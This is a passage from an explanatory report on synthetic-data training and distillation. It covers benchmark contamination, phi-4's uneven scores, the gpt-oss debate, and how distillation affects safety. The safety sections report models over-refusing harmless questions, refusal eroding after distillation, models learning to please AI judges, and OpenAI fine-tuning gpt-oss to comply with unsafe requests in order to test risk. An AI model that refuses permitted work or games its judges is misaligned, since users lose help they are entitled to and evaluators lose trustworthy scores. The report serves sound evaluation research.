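Other alterations make the problems harder as well as different. GSM-Plus changes numbers and adds irrelevant information, and the SDAR-Chat models also did significantly worse on it than on GSM8K. Some of that drop could come from inflated GSM8K scores, but irrelevant information would also make the problems harder for a model with no exposure to GSM8K. ConStat's comparison with other models helps here because it shows how much a typical model's score drops.

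*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes GSM8K+, which keeps the wording and numbers of the original GSM8K problems but changes the definitions of the arithmetic operations, so the old answers are wrong. The paper compares the two versions using a contamination measure called CoDeC, not accuracy. CoDeC checks whether showing a model other examples from a benchmark makes it less confident about the text of a question, as tends to happen with text it has memorised. Across four small models, confidence fell for 21 to 78% of GSM8K questions and for none in GSM8K+. The paper concludes that the models had memorised some of GSM8K's text. That is plausible, but the extra examples may also be more useful in GSM8K+, where ordinary arithmetic no longer gives the right answer.

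### phi-4 and the November 2024 competitions

Public examinations are an easy source of new questions with known dates. phi-4's developers used the AMC 10 and AMC 12, the entry-level contests for the American Mathematical Olympiad programme. More than 150,000 students take them each year. The developers used contests held after they had collected the training data, and ran the test only after fixing every training setting, so they could not have picked the version that happened to do best on it.

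phi-4 took all four papers 100 times, and the *Phi-4 Technical Report* gives its average score out of 150. It beat other models of its size and several much larger ones. QwQ, an early reasoning model with more than twice as many parameters, averaged 124.5 points, but the developers put it in a different class because it wrote four times as much text to get there.

The 100 runs make the average look more precise than it is. As *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes about similar tests, repeated runs reduce the random variation in the answers to each question but do not add any questions. Four AMC papers contain at most 100 different questions. The choice of questions alone could therefore give a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, or 7.5 points out of 150, which the report's error bars do not include. Comparisons with other models are more reliable than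 this error suggests, because all the models answered the same questions.

This is good evidence that phi-4 could solve new competition problems, since memorised answers cannot explain the result. It is weaker evidence about whether phi-4's scores on older tests were inflated. The developers argue that it shows phi-4's high score on MATH is not due to overfitting, but they did not report its results on older AMC papers, so there are no earlier scores to compare with the new ones. A model can do very well on a new test and still have an inflated score on an old one, as Phi-2 probably did.

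Contest papers also repeat the same topics and tricks every year. Phi-4 trained on tens of millions of problems and solutions that its developers had collected, so it may have been as thoroughly prepared for the AMC as the keenest students, who work through past papers too. Those students' scores are genuine, but a good AMC score doesn't prove that they can do other kinds of mathematics.

### Distilled models on later exams

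Whether an exam is new to a model depends on when the model was released. *Seirênes* (2026) gives the example of AIME 2025, a harder American contest held in February 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5 but before that of the Qwen3 versions in the study. The Qwen3 versions could therefore have trained on it, but Qwen2.5 could not. For a distilled model, the exam should also be newer than the teacher, because a teacher that has trained on the questions may pass on what it learned.

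Short exams also give unreliable scores. AIME papers have 15 questions, and researchers usually combine two, so each question is worth more than 3 percentage points. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports that a model's score can differ by 15 points between two runs. It also reports that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory, yet fail on tests written after their training.

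Older and newer exams are also hard to compare because nobody has matched their difficulty. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs scored about 1 mark higher, out of 7, on competition problems from before its training cutoff than on later ones. For o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the difference was about 0.4 marks. The paper treats this as a sign of contamination, but only 29 problems were recent enough to be new to all three models, and those may have been harder.

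LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems with their dates, so researchers can test a model on recent ones. *Seed-Coder* (2025) used problems from October 2024 to February 2025. A model with about 8 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, solved 39.0% of them, more than similar distilled models. A version that its developers trained by rewarding correct programs scored 14.6 points higher. The problems had been public for several months when the paper appeared, so their dates alone do not rule out contamination.

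The clearest new result for a model trained on a teacher's reasoning comes from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes how the developers collected 22,000 problems and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write out its reasoning on them, producing 1.2 million examples for a compact model and nearly 480,000 for a larger one. They trained both models on these examples and then with reinforcement learning. Their competition system took the olympiad before the problems were public, under the contestants' time and submission limits. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human contestant scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12.

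Neither the system nor its teacher can have memorised those problems. But the developers built this version specifically for the olympiad and gave it a procedure for generating and correcting many attempts, so the score also reflects a lot of preparation for one kind of contest. The score doesn't show how much of the ability came from the teacher's reasoning, because reinforcement learning and the correction procedure contributed too. Giving the same system a large, loosely specified programming job would be a better test of how far its skill extends.

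## Strong and weak areas of models trained on synthetic data

A model can do well on new mathematics contests and still be poor at remembering facts or following instructions. Its contest score accurately measures its skill at contest mathematics but would overstate its general ability. Researchers need to test other skills to find out how narrow the model's ability is, because more contest questions would not reveal this.

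An average over popular benchmarks is a poor guide to a model's strong and weak areas, because many of these benchmarks test similar things. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* includes phi-4's weak results along with its strong ones. The table uses scores from the report to compare phi-4 with its teacher, GPT-4o, and with two sizes of Qwen 2.5. SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, IFEval tests whether answers follow exact instructions about things like layout, and PhiBench is an unpublished test made by phi-4's developers.

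| Test | phi-4 (14B) | Qwen 2.5 (14B) | Qwen 2.5 (72B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.8 | 79.9 | 85.3 | 88.1 |
| GPQA | 56.1 | 42.9 | 49.0 | 50.6 |
| MATH | 80.4 | 75.6 | 80.0 | 74.6 |
| HumanEval | 82.6 | 72.1 | 80.4 | 90.6 |
| **Average of these four** | **76.0** | **67.6** | **73.7** | **76.0** |
| SimpleQA | 3.0 | 5.4 | 10.2 | 39.4 |
| IFEval | 63.0 | 78.7 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| PhiBench | 56.2 | 49.8 | 64.6 | 72.4 |

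Phi-4 and GPT-4o have exactly the same average on the first four tests, but GPT-4o's average is nearly 10 points higher when SimpleQA and IFEval are included.

phi-4 beat its teacher on GPQA and MATH, which its developers take as evidence that their methods do more than copy the teacher. The GPQA lead is only 11 questions out of 198, so it could be chance. The MATH lead is more convincing, because phi-4 also did well on the AMC contests held after its training.

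GPT-4o led phi-4 by 16 points on PhiBench. Phi-4's developers had used this test to tune the model, so any bias should have favoured phi-4. The result suggests that the popular benchmarks overstate phi-4's ability relative to GPT-4o. The cause could be PhiBench's original questions, which would expose memorised answers, or its broader tasks, such as debugging programs and finding mistakes in proofs. Phi-4 led the Qwen model of the same size by 8 points on the four popular tests and still led it by 6 on PhiBench.

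Some of phi-4's unevenness arose after pretraining, in a final stage that trained it on pairs of answers judged by GPT-4o. This stage raised its score by 9 points on ArenaHard, a benchmark that also uses a GPT-4 model as judge, but by less than 2 on PhiBench. Part of the ArenaHard gain may therefore come from learning to write answers that such judges rate highly. The final stage also lowered phi-4's score on DROP, a reading test, from 86.1 to 75.5, though the developers doubt that this score reflects its real performance.

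### Missing facts and refusals

The developers also argue that 3.0 on SimpleQA makes phi-4 look worse than it is. One SimpleQA question asks how many more votes Freeman Freeman-Thomas won than George Sandys in the 1906 Bodmin by-election. At first, phi-4 almost always invented an answer to such questions. The developers had it attempt trivia questions several times, then trained it to decline the ones it usually got wrong. Declining can lower the SimpleQA score, which is

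**F1 = 2 × correct answers / (all questions + attempted questions)**

A model that attempts 100 questions and gets 6 right scores 6%. A second model that declines 94 of them and gets 3 of the other 6 right scores just under 5.7%, although most people would rather use it.

This point about the score is fair, but it explains little of the gap between phi-4 and GPT-4o. The formula implies that phi-4 answered at most 3% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o at least 24%. According to the report, small models can answer only 5 to 10% correctly. Even if phi-4 had guessed every time and reached 10%, it would have been almost 30 points behind GPT-4o.

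Model size explains more. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 5.4, and phi-4 scored slightly higher before its final training phase. The larger Qwen scored 10.2, but Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 20.9, so models of similar size can differ a lot in recall.

The smaller Qwen model scored nearly 16 points more than phi-4 on IFEval, so size does not explain phi-4's weaker result. The developers acknowledge the weakness and attribute it partly to their synthetic data, which concentrated on questions and reasoning. They expect that synthetic data about following instructions would fix it. If they are right, the problem is what the data covered rather than the fact that a model wrote it.

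### Training without web text

To see what web text contributes, the phi-4 team trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone, with more than 20 passes over each source. It trained a second model on equal shares of synthetic text and rewritten web pages. The table shows how many points each model scored above or below phi-3-medium, an earlier model trained on both web and synthetic text.

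| Benchmark | Synthetic only | Synthetic and rewritten web pages |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | +4.0 | +4.1 |
| GSM8K | +2.2 | +1.8 |
| HumanEval | +12.1 | +13.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| MBPP | +5.0 | +7.6 |
| MATH | +4.9 | +8.1 |
| TriviaQA | −14.8 | −7.7 |
| **Average** | **+1.8** | **+3.8** |

The average score rose for both models even though they lost a lot of factual knowledge. The report also says that models trained only on synthetic data hallucinated more, but it gives no figures. Rewriting web pages seems to preserve some of their facts, since the second model lost only about half as much on TriviaQA.

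This comparison does not isolate the effect of removing web text, because the new models also had newer synthetic data than phi-3-medium. The team's comparison of data mixtures in 7-billion-parameter models isolates it better, because it varied three-quarters of the training text and kept the rest the same. A model with both synthetic and web text in the varied part scored almost 10 points higher on TriviaQA than one with only synthetic text there, but about 4 points lower on MMLU and 5 lower on MATH.

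That web-heavy mixture had the same average score as the mixture the team chose for phi-4, but it scored 6.9 points higher on TriviaQA and 4.3 points lower on HumanEval.

### Shortcuts in synthetic examples

Synthetic data might also make a model less robust at the task it is trained on. A model that relies on a shortcut may write examples in which the shortcut works, and training on them could make it rely on the shortcut more. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) tested this on a task where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first.

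Models often assume that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not follow from "The judge thanked the lawyer", even though the words are the same. The assumption usually works on MultiNLI, a general test, but not on HANS, which was designed to catch it.

The researchers made six starting models by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on different amounts of MultiNLI data, from none to about 392,000 examples. Another copy of Llama 2, trained on the same data, generated 1.8 million new examples. The researchers then trained each starting model on between 18,000 and 73,000 of these, or on the same number of original examples.

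For starting models with little previous training, enough synthetic examples raised MultiNLI accuracy about as much as the original ones did. The researchers expected HANS accuracy to fall at the same time, but it clearly did so for only one of the six starting models. It also fell, though not steadily, for the model with the most previous training. In most cases, the original examples improved HANS accuracy more or harmed it less, so the synthetic data had a weakness that MultiNLI accuracy did not show.

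The harm was probably small because the synthetic examples did not favour the shortcut much. Pairs in which the second sentence used only words from the first were about twice as common as in the original data, but this was so whether or not the second sentence followed from the first. When Zhang and Pavlick selected examples so that the shortcut always worked, accuracy on the HANS questions designed to expose it fell towards zero.

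The study covers one shortcut in one fairly weak model, which learned from a copy of itself. A stronger teacher might write examples with fewer shortcuts, or with different ones that HANS does not test.

### How much synthetic text to mix in

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on proportions. The researchers trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produced the synthetic text by rewriting web pages or writing new textbook chapters. The researchers then measured how well each trained model predicted 14 kinds of English text and a set of Wikipedia articles, none of it code or mathematics.

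Models trained only on textbooks predicted this text notably worse than models trained only on web pages. Models trained on a mixture with two-thirds textbooks also did worse than those trained on web pages alone. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture with one-third textbooks did better than one trained on web pages alone after about 20 billion tokens, but this advantage seemed to shrink in larger models. For smaller models and datasets, the best share of textbooks was often below 5%.

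Rewritten web pages were more useful, and worked best when they made up about 30% of the training data. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds original pages reached the same prediction accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on original pages alone.

phi-4's developers used a larger share, with 40% synthetic text and another 15% rewritten web pages. The two teams were measuring different things. The phi-4 team compared mixtures by their benchmark scores, many of them for mathematics and code, which Kang and colleagues left out. A large share of textbooks may improve problem solving while making a model worse at predicting ordinary writing, which would be another case of narrow ability. But Kang's team reported no benchmark scores, and phi-4's teacher was much stronger than the Mistral model, so the two sets of results may differ for other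 reasons.

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, fine-tuned Pythia models on mixtures of original examples and the models' own output, without removing mistakes. The synthetic share ranged up to 50%, and scores on all five tests fell as it grew. The GSM8K score of a model with 6.9 billion parameters fell from 24.1% to 22.8% with one-fifth synthetic data and to 14.2% with half.

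The paper calls shares of synthetic data up to 20% safe, but its figures are too inconsistent to support an exact limit. For the same model with 30% synthetic data, it gives a GSM8K score of 19.3% in one table and 23.8% in another. Mathematics and code suffered most, but phi-4's synthetic data helped in those areas. phi-4 had a stronger teacher, and its developers tested synthetic code by running it. A safe share for a model's own unchecked output is therefore weak evidence of how much textbook-style data from a better model is safe.

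### The dispute over gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with downloadable parameters since 2019. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported scores close to those of OpenAI's commercial model o4-mini on several tests of mathematics, science and code. Some users found the models surprisingly ignorant outside these areas.

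In *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, Goedecke guessed that the gpt-oss models had been trained on synthetic or heavily filtered text. He cited their uneven performance, including poor SimpleQA scores and little knowledge of popular culture. He also noted that Sébastien Bubeck, who led the Phi work at Microsoft, had moved to OpenAI. He suggested that OpenAI wanted high benchmark scores and a model that would not embarrass it, but said he had no inside knowledge. VentureBeat quoted other developers who had reached the same conclusion. One called the models "extremely spiky", and another posted a poem into which gpt-oss had inserted an integral.

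The model card describes trillions of tokens of training text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, but does not mention how much of it was synthetic.

gpt-oss-120b had mixed results in independent tests. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, ranked it above all other American models with downloadable parameters, but below the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B. On Aider Polyglot, a programming test, it scored 41.8%, while DeepSeek R1 scored 56.9%. That low programming score counts against the theory that OpenAI had sacrificed everything else for mathematics and code. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned that some early problems might be caused by the companies hosting the models.

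*Is GPT-OSS Good?* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two gpt-oss models with six others on ten benchmarks. It describes their results as mid-tier, but they had the two lowest averages. Those averages are hard to trust. The team gave gpt-oss-120b 66% on MMLU, while OpenAI reported 90%. They generally limited answers to 2,000 tokens, though gpt-oss-20b uses over 20,000 on a typical AIME problem, and they averaged their own results with published ones. Phi-4 Reasoning, a later version of phi-4, came third despite being the smallest model, so resembling Phi would not explain why the gpt-oss models came last.

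The SimpleQA scores also reveal less than they seem to, because neither gpt-oss model scores unusually low for its size. gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% of the questions correctly, gpt-oss-20b 6.7% and o4-mini 23.4%. OpenAI attributes the difference to size. Unlike phi-4, the gpt-oss models attempted nearly every question, and their F1 scores work out to about 17 and 7. That puts gpt-oss-120b between Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, and gpt-oss-20b slightly ahead of Qwen 2.5 14B.

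### Evidence from inside the models

The released parameters provide more direct evidence about the data. OpenAI's models treat some long phrases as single tokens, including advertising phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. A model cannot work out what such a token means from its characters, because it does not process them separately. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke asked gpt-oss and GPT-5 to translate 50 of these tokens. The models recognised only some, which suggests that those had appeared in their training data.

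A commenter objected that the measure Finke used to pick out unusual tokens depends on many things besides the training data. The criticism is fair, but the translation test does not use that measure. A developer seems to have little reason to generate such phrases for a textbook, so at least some of the text probably came from the web.

Researchers can also check whether a model can reproduce published books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books* (Cooper et al., 2025) tested 17 models on 50 books and found that the amount memorised varied by both model and book. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) reports that a modified gpt-oss-20b reproduced passages from three of the six books that researcher Jack Morris tried. The model may have trained on those books, or on the output of a teacher model that had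 memorised them.

Finding some human writing in gpt-oss's training data does not rule out training like phi-4's, or show how much of the rest was synthetic. At least a quarter of phi-4's pretraining text came from filtered web pages, books, academic papers and similar sources, although Goedecke describes the Phi models as trained only on synthetic data.

### What an uneven profile can prove

Researchers can't identify a model's training data from uneven scores alone, because such scores have too many possible causes. OpenAI pretrained gpt-oss on text with a focus on science and code, then trained it further on problems in mathematics, science and programming. Either choice could produce strong reasoning and patchy general knowledge, even if people had written all the pretraining text. phi-4's DROP score fell because of a late stage of training, and its SimpleQA score fell partly because the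 model learned to decline questions. To show that synthetic text caused a weakness, researchers need to train otherwise identical models with and without that text, as the phi-4 team did with its data mixtures.

A model's scores can be uneven without the high ones being inflated. The knowledge cutoff of gpt-oss is June 2024, which falls between the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 contests. Without tools, gpt-oss-20b scored 92.1% on the first and 91.7% on the second, and gpt-oss-120b scored 95.8% and 92.5%. The exams are too short for either difference to be meaningful. The later contest may have been easier, and OpenAI does not give dates for the problems it used after pretraining. Still, these scores look like real skill at contest mathematics, even though both models answer most SimpleQA questions incorrectly.

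## What safety evaluations of distilled models can show

Some safety evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, such as how much a model could help someone work with a harmful virus or break into a computer network. Others measure behaviour, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and admits what it doesn't know. Score inflation makes a model look more dangerous than it is on the first kind of test and better behaved than it is on the second.

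If a student model's training exercises resemble a public test of hazardous biology, and its score rises by 20 points but its ability by only 5, evaluators will think it more dangerous than it is. This may keep a harmless model from people who could use it. If the training data also contains refusals of requests much like those in a public refusal test, the model's score on that test may rise far more than its readiness to refuse harmful requests in general. Evaluators will then think the model safer than it is, which may lead a developer to release a harmful one.

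Scores can also be too low. A model that knows the answer to a question about viruses gets no marks if it declines to answer or can't follow the test's format.

| Kind of test | If the score is too high | If the score is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Risk looks greater than it is (leaked or practised questions) | Risk looks smaller than it is (refusals, unfamiliar format) |
| Refusal or honesty | Risk looks smaller than it is (familiar prompts) | Risk looks greater than it is (marking errors) |

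Somebody who has shown that a distilled model's mathematics score is inflated therefore can't assume that its safety results are too alarming.

### Dangers outside the test

A capability test can give an accurate score and still miss a danger if it doesn't cover the model's strengths. For example, phi-4 was strong at competition mathematics but weak at recalling facts. A test of hazardous facts would probably make such a model look harmless. But somebody with a textbook or a search engine can supply the facts, and may need the model only for the reasoning. OpenAI allowed for this with gpt-oss-120b, which also got most SimpleQA questions wrong, by training a version to browse the web before testing its ability in dangerous biology.

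A model can also do well on one kind of safety test and much worse on another. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models and combined the results into nine scores out of 100. phi-4 scored 99.0 for safety alignment, which covers how a model handles openly harmful requests, but only 56.8 for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Among the 20 models with the best overall results, only one beat phi-4 on safety alignment, while 15 beat it on jailbreak resistance.

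phi-4's scores for safety alignment and resistance to jailbreaks were close to those of its teacher, GPT-4o, which scored 97.5 and 51.4. phi-4's weakness against jailbreaks is therefore not evidence that it learned only the obvious refusals from its teacher. phi-4 did refuse harmless requests more often, scoring 86.3 to GPT-4o's 94.4 on tests of answering them. Because phi-4 also had safety training of its own, even this comparison can't show which habits came from the teacher.

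A single jailbreak score also leaves out a lot about a model's safety. Within each jailbreak test, Deniz and colleagues found an average gap of 47 points between a model's best and worst categories. The gpt-oss models did about as well as o4-mini against known jailbreaks, but generally did worse at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

The most dramatic result in *aiXamine* is harder to interpret. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 cut one base model's adversarial robustness from 56.9 to 2.6. The test uses simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, with small changes to the text meant to confuse the model. It does not involve harmful requests. Deniz and colleagues argue that a student trained only on its teacher's exact text becomes overconfident, so a small change can lead it to a wrong answer. But a model that guessed between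 two or three options would score between 33 and 50. A score of 2.6 suggests that the student often failed to answer in the expected form, which would be a different problem from overconfidence. A second distillation method raised robustness in one of the two base models they tried, so distillation does not always reduce it.

### Learning to refuse without learning when

A teacher's text shows a student model which requests the teacher refused, but usually not why. Suppose most refused requests in the training data contain words such as "kill" or "bomb". The student can reproduce the refusals by learning something about harm or by learning to refuse requests that contain these words. Either rule would fit the training data and produce a high score on a public test with similar prompts.

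A student model that relies on alarming words to identify harmful requests can make mistakes near the boundary between harmful and harmless ones. It may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, yet help with a harmful request written in polite, technical language. Developers need pairs of training examples that look alike but deserve different answers to prevent this shortcut, and evaluators need such pairs to detect it.

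A teacher model that refuses a harmful request usually does so in its first few words, so its text rarely contains a harmful answer that breaks off halfway. A student trained on that text therefore gets little or no training in how to stop once it has begun to comply.

### Harmless moral questions

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, found signs of a misplaced boundary in models trained to reason step by step. They compared five ordinary chat models with ten reasoning models from three training routes. Three of the ten had supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, three had reinforcement learning, and four were students of DeepSeek-R1. (The first and last routes overlap, since distillation through text is also fine-tuning on worked reasoning.)

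In one test, models had to answer 1,000 short moral questions with "wrong" or "not wrong". In a typical question, someone tells a scared little brother that his visit to the dentist will hurt. The distilled models refused to answer 32.00% of these harmless questions on average, compared with 0.52% for the chat models. The researchers also repeated the questions with instructions to ignore human morality, and counted refusals of this version as successes. Another test asked about news from late 2025, after every model's training data ended. A model without a search tool should usually admit that it doesn't know the answers.

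| Models | Harmless moral questions refused (%) | Refused when told to ignore morality (%) | Questions about later news declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat models | 0.5 | 0.5 | 24.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.7 | 78.1 | 77.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.8 | 12.7 | 16.7 |
| Distillation | 32.0 | 21.4 | 8.2 |

The distilled models refused the harmless questions more often than the manipulated versions, but they declined the news questions much less often than the chat models did, so they had not simply become more cautious. On a separate set of harmful requests, the safety score fell from 80% for chat models to 20% for distilled ones. An evaluator might have called the distilled models overcautious after running only the moral questions, but would have called them reckless after running only the harmful requests.

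At least one change was an improvement. After seeing examples of how to protect personal details, the distilled models leaked such details in 5% of cases, compared with 22% for the chat models.

The 0.52% is an average for five separate chat models, not a measurement of the distilled models before distillation. Four of them match a distilled model in family and size but may differ in other ways, including how much safety training they had. All four distilled models had the same teacher, and their refusal rates ranged from 16% to 50%, so the average of 32% is a poor guide to other distilled models.

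Some of the responses counted as refusals may not have been real refusals. The smallest of the models with supervised fine-tuning refused every harmless question at first, but none after it had seen five worked examples. The examples would be unlikely to remove a real tendency to refuse moral questions so completely, so they probably showed the model what kind of answer to give. The distilled models' average refusal rate instead rose to 57% with examples. If the marking treats any response without a clear verdict as a refusal, it would not distinguish rambling from caution. Somebody would need to read the answers to find out which it was.

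Kini and colleagues tested only models with up to 14 billion parameters, and they judged final answers and not the reasoning before them.

### How harmless training weakens refusal

A stronger design tests the same student before and after distillation. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) used this design on three small chat models that already had safety training. Each learned from a larger model in its own family, using the roughly 15,000 everyday instructions in Dolly. Half of the training signal came from the teacher's probabilities and half from Dolly's own answers. The procedure was not meant to affect refusals.

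The researchers trained each student once in its usual chat format, with special markers for the user's and the model's turns, and once on the same text without the markers. They then tested every student in the chat format. For three public tests, the table shows the share of harmful requests that led to a harmful answer, according to an automatic judge.

| Student and test | Before (%) | After plain-text distillation (%) | After chat-format distillation (%) |
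|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | | | |
| AdvBench | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| **Gemma 2 2B** | | | |
| AdvBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| **Qwen 2.5 3B** | | | |
| AdvBench | 0.0 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

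Distillation in the chat format weakened refusal in every row, but the size of the loss depended heavily on the test. Testing with AdvBench alone would have shown Gemma complying with 4% of requests, but it complied with more than half on SORRY-Bench.

Training without the markers did less damage, but it also taught the students less. Gemma's instruction-following score rose from 22.4 to 23.6 with plain text and to 30.2 with the chat format. The apparent protection may therefore come partly from the training having less effect overall.

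Budathoki and colleagues think the student's format matters most, but giving the chat format to only the student raised its compliance by 1 to 2 points, far less than giving it to both models. In the two model families they tested this way, the large losses appeared only when student and teacher used the same format, and it isn't clear why.

The teacher may not cause all of the loss of refusal either. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, with no teacher, Gemma complied with 53% of SORRY-Bench requests, about the same as after distillation. On HarmBench, however, Llama complied with 40% of requests after distillation in the chat format and 23% after ordinary fine-tuning. Further training of any kind can weaken refusal, and distillation sometimes weakens it more than ordinary fine-tuning does. The study used small student models and trained only a small set of added parameters, so the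 figures may not apply to larger models or to training all of a model's parameters.

### Making safety a target of distillation

Distillation can also carry safety from teacher to student if developers aim for it. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SafeLM as the teacher. Its developers had built safety into pretraining by rewriting risky web pages with more context and turning the worst into conversations in which the model refuses. Safety built in this way tends to survive later fine-tuning better than safety training added at the end, but SafeLM is otherwise a weak model.

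The student writes its own response to a prompt from the safety data, and at each position the training compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's:

**mismatch at one position = the sum, over possible tokens, of p × log(p / q)**

Here p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. If the student gives 40% to a word that would begin a harmful answer and the teacher gives it 1%, that word adds about 1.5 to the mismatch (using natural logarithms). If the teacher gives it 30%, it adds only about 0.1. Training reduces the total mismatch, so it corrects the student where it goes wrong. This is called on-policy distillation. Off-policy distillation compares the models on text the teacher wrote, where many of the student's mistakes never occur.

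The researchers gave this safety term 70% of the weight. The other 30% went to training on ordinary conversations and standard safety examples, to preserve the student's general ability. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, averaged over four public tests, before and after fine-tuning it on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems. All the students in the table started from the same 1.7-billion-parameter model.

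| Safety training | Complied before arithmetic (%) | Complied after arithmetic (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety fine-tuning, no teacher | 2.6 | 14.2 | 48.0 |
| Teacher with standard safety fine-tuning, on-policy | 1.8 | 15.8 | 48.1 |
| SafeLM as teacher, off-policy | 0.3 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
| SafeLM as teacher, on-policy | 0.2 | 5.2 | 48.2 |
| SafeLM itself, after the same safety fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27.4 |

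Before the arithmetic, a refusal test would have shown little difference between the students. The student that learned from SafeLM's own text looked almost perfect then, but afterwards it was about as compliant as those that had never learned from SafeLM. This fits the idea that a student can copy a teacher's refusals on familiar prompts without acquiring whatever makes them robust.

The benefit was smaller for larger students from another family. After the arithmetic, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 11.9% of harmful requests, compared with 16.7% for one with only standard safety fine-tuning. The advantage disappeared when harmful examples made up a fifth or more of the later fine-tuning data. The study had only one teacher of this kind, because few exist. The four tests contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly. The students'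 general ability makes it unlikely that they refuse everything, but testing them on harmless requests that contain alarming words would be a better check.

Equal practice therefore has a different purpose in refusal tests than in capability tests, where it helps to correct scores distorted by the format. In refusal tests, practice on harmless tasks shows whether the model will still refuse after customers adapt it. Because this practice may also change the behaviour that evaluators set out to measure, they need to test refusal both before and after it.

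### Reporting what distillation loses

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, April 2026) proposes that developers routinely report such losses. Wang argues that distillation papers typically show that a student matches its teacher on a headline score, then treat this as evidence that it has kept the teacher's ability. Two models with the same accuracy may still differ in the confidence they assign to their answers, which requests they refuse and how they recover from mistakes.

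Wang calls these differences off-metric losses and defines them roughly as

**off-metric loss = the average difference between teacher and student over a set of stress-test prompts**

For refusals, the difference on a prompt could be 1 if only one of the models refuses and 0 otherwise. If they disagree on 30 of 200 prompts, the loss is 0.15. The choice of prompts matters more than how the loss is calculated. To test students meant to refuse harmful requests, Wang recommends harmful requests close to the boundary, harmless requests that are hard to recognise as harmless, jailbreaks in several languages, and tests of whether the model refuses selectively.

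Developers would publish the results in a short Distillation Loss Statement. It would describe the student's purpose, the score they used to judge success, the other abilities that matter for that purpose, and how they tried to preserve them. It would also list the stress tests, the losses they found, those they did not measure, and those they consider acceptable, and explain what users should conclude.

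The proposal is based on a review of earlier work. In one example, student models trained to handle computer code kept their usual accuracy but behaved differently from their teachers in up to 62% of cases when researchers rewrote programs without changing what the programs did. Wang accepts that a full account would be expensive and that outsiders can observe only some of a commercial teacher's behaviour. He also points out that a difference is not always a loss, because a student may improve on its teacher, for example by refusing fewer harmless requests.

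A student that perfectly copies a weak teacher has no off-metric loss under the formula, but it is still unsafe. By this measure, phi-4 would do well on jailbreaks because GPT-4o scored just as poorly. The statement also leaves developers to decide which losses matter. If everyone uses the same published stress tests, developers can train for those too, so outside evaluators would still need their own prompts.

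### Fine-tuning before testing

A model that refuses dangerous requests may still be capable of fulfilling them. This matters most when developers release a model's parameters, because anyone can then fine-tune the refusals away and the developers cannot withdraw the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. The same method works for a distilled model, though OpenAI does not describe gpt-oss as one.

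OpenAI assumed a skilled attacker with good training software and a large computing budget. It first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then trained one version for biology, using web browsing practice and data from human experts, and another for cybersecurity, using hacking puzzles. This method estimates the most that one model can do, whereas train-before-test aims for a fair comparison between models.

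The company's safety advisory group concluded that neither version reached "High" capability as the company's own rules define it. The biology results show how much such a conclusion depends on the test. On multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, every model scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On TroubleshootingBench, where models had to write their answers, none reached the equivalent expert score of 36.4%. Neither set of questions had been published, so leaks are unlikely to explain the difference. The tests cover somewhat different material, and finding a mistake unaided is also harder than choosing between explanations.

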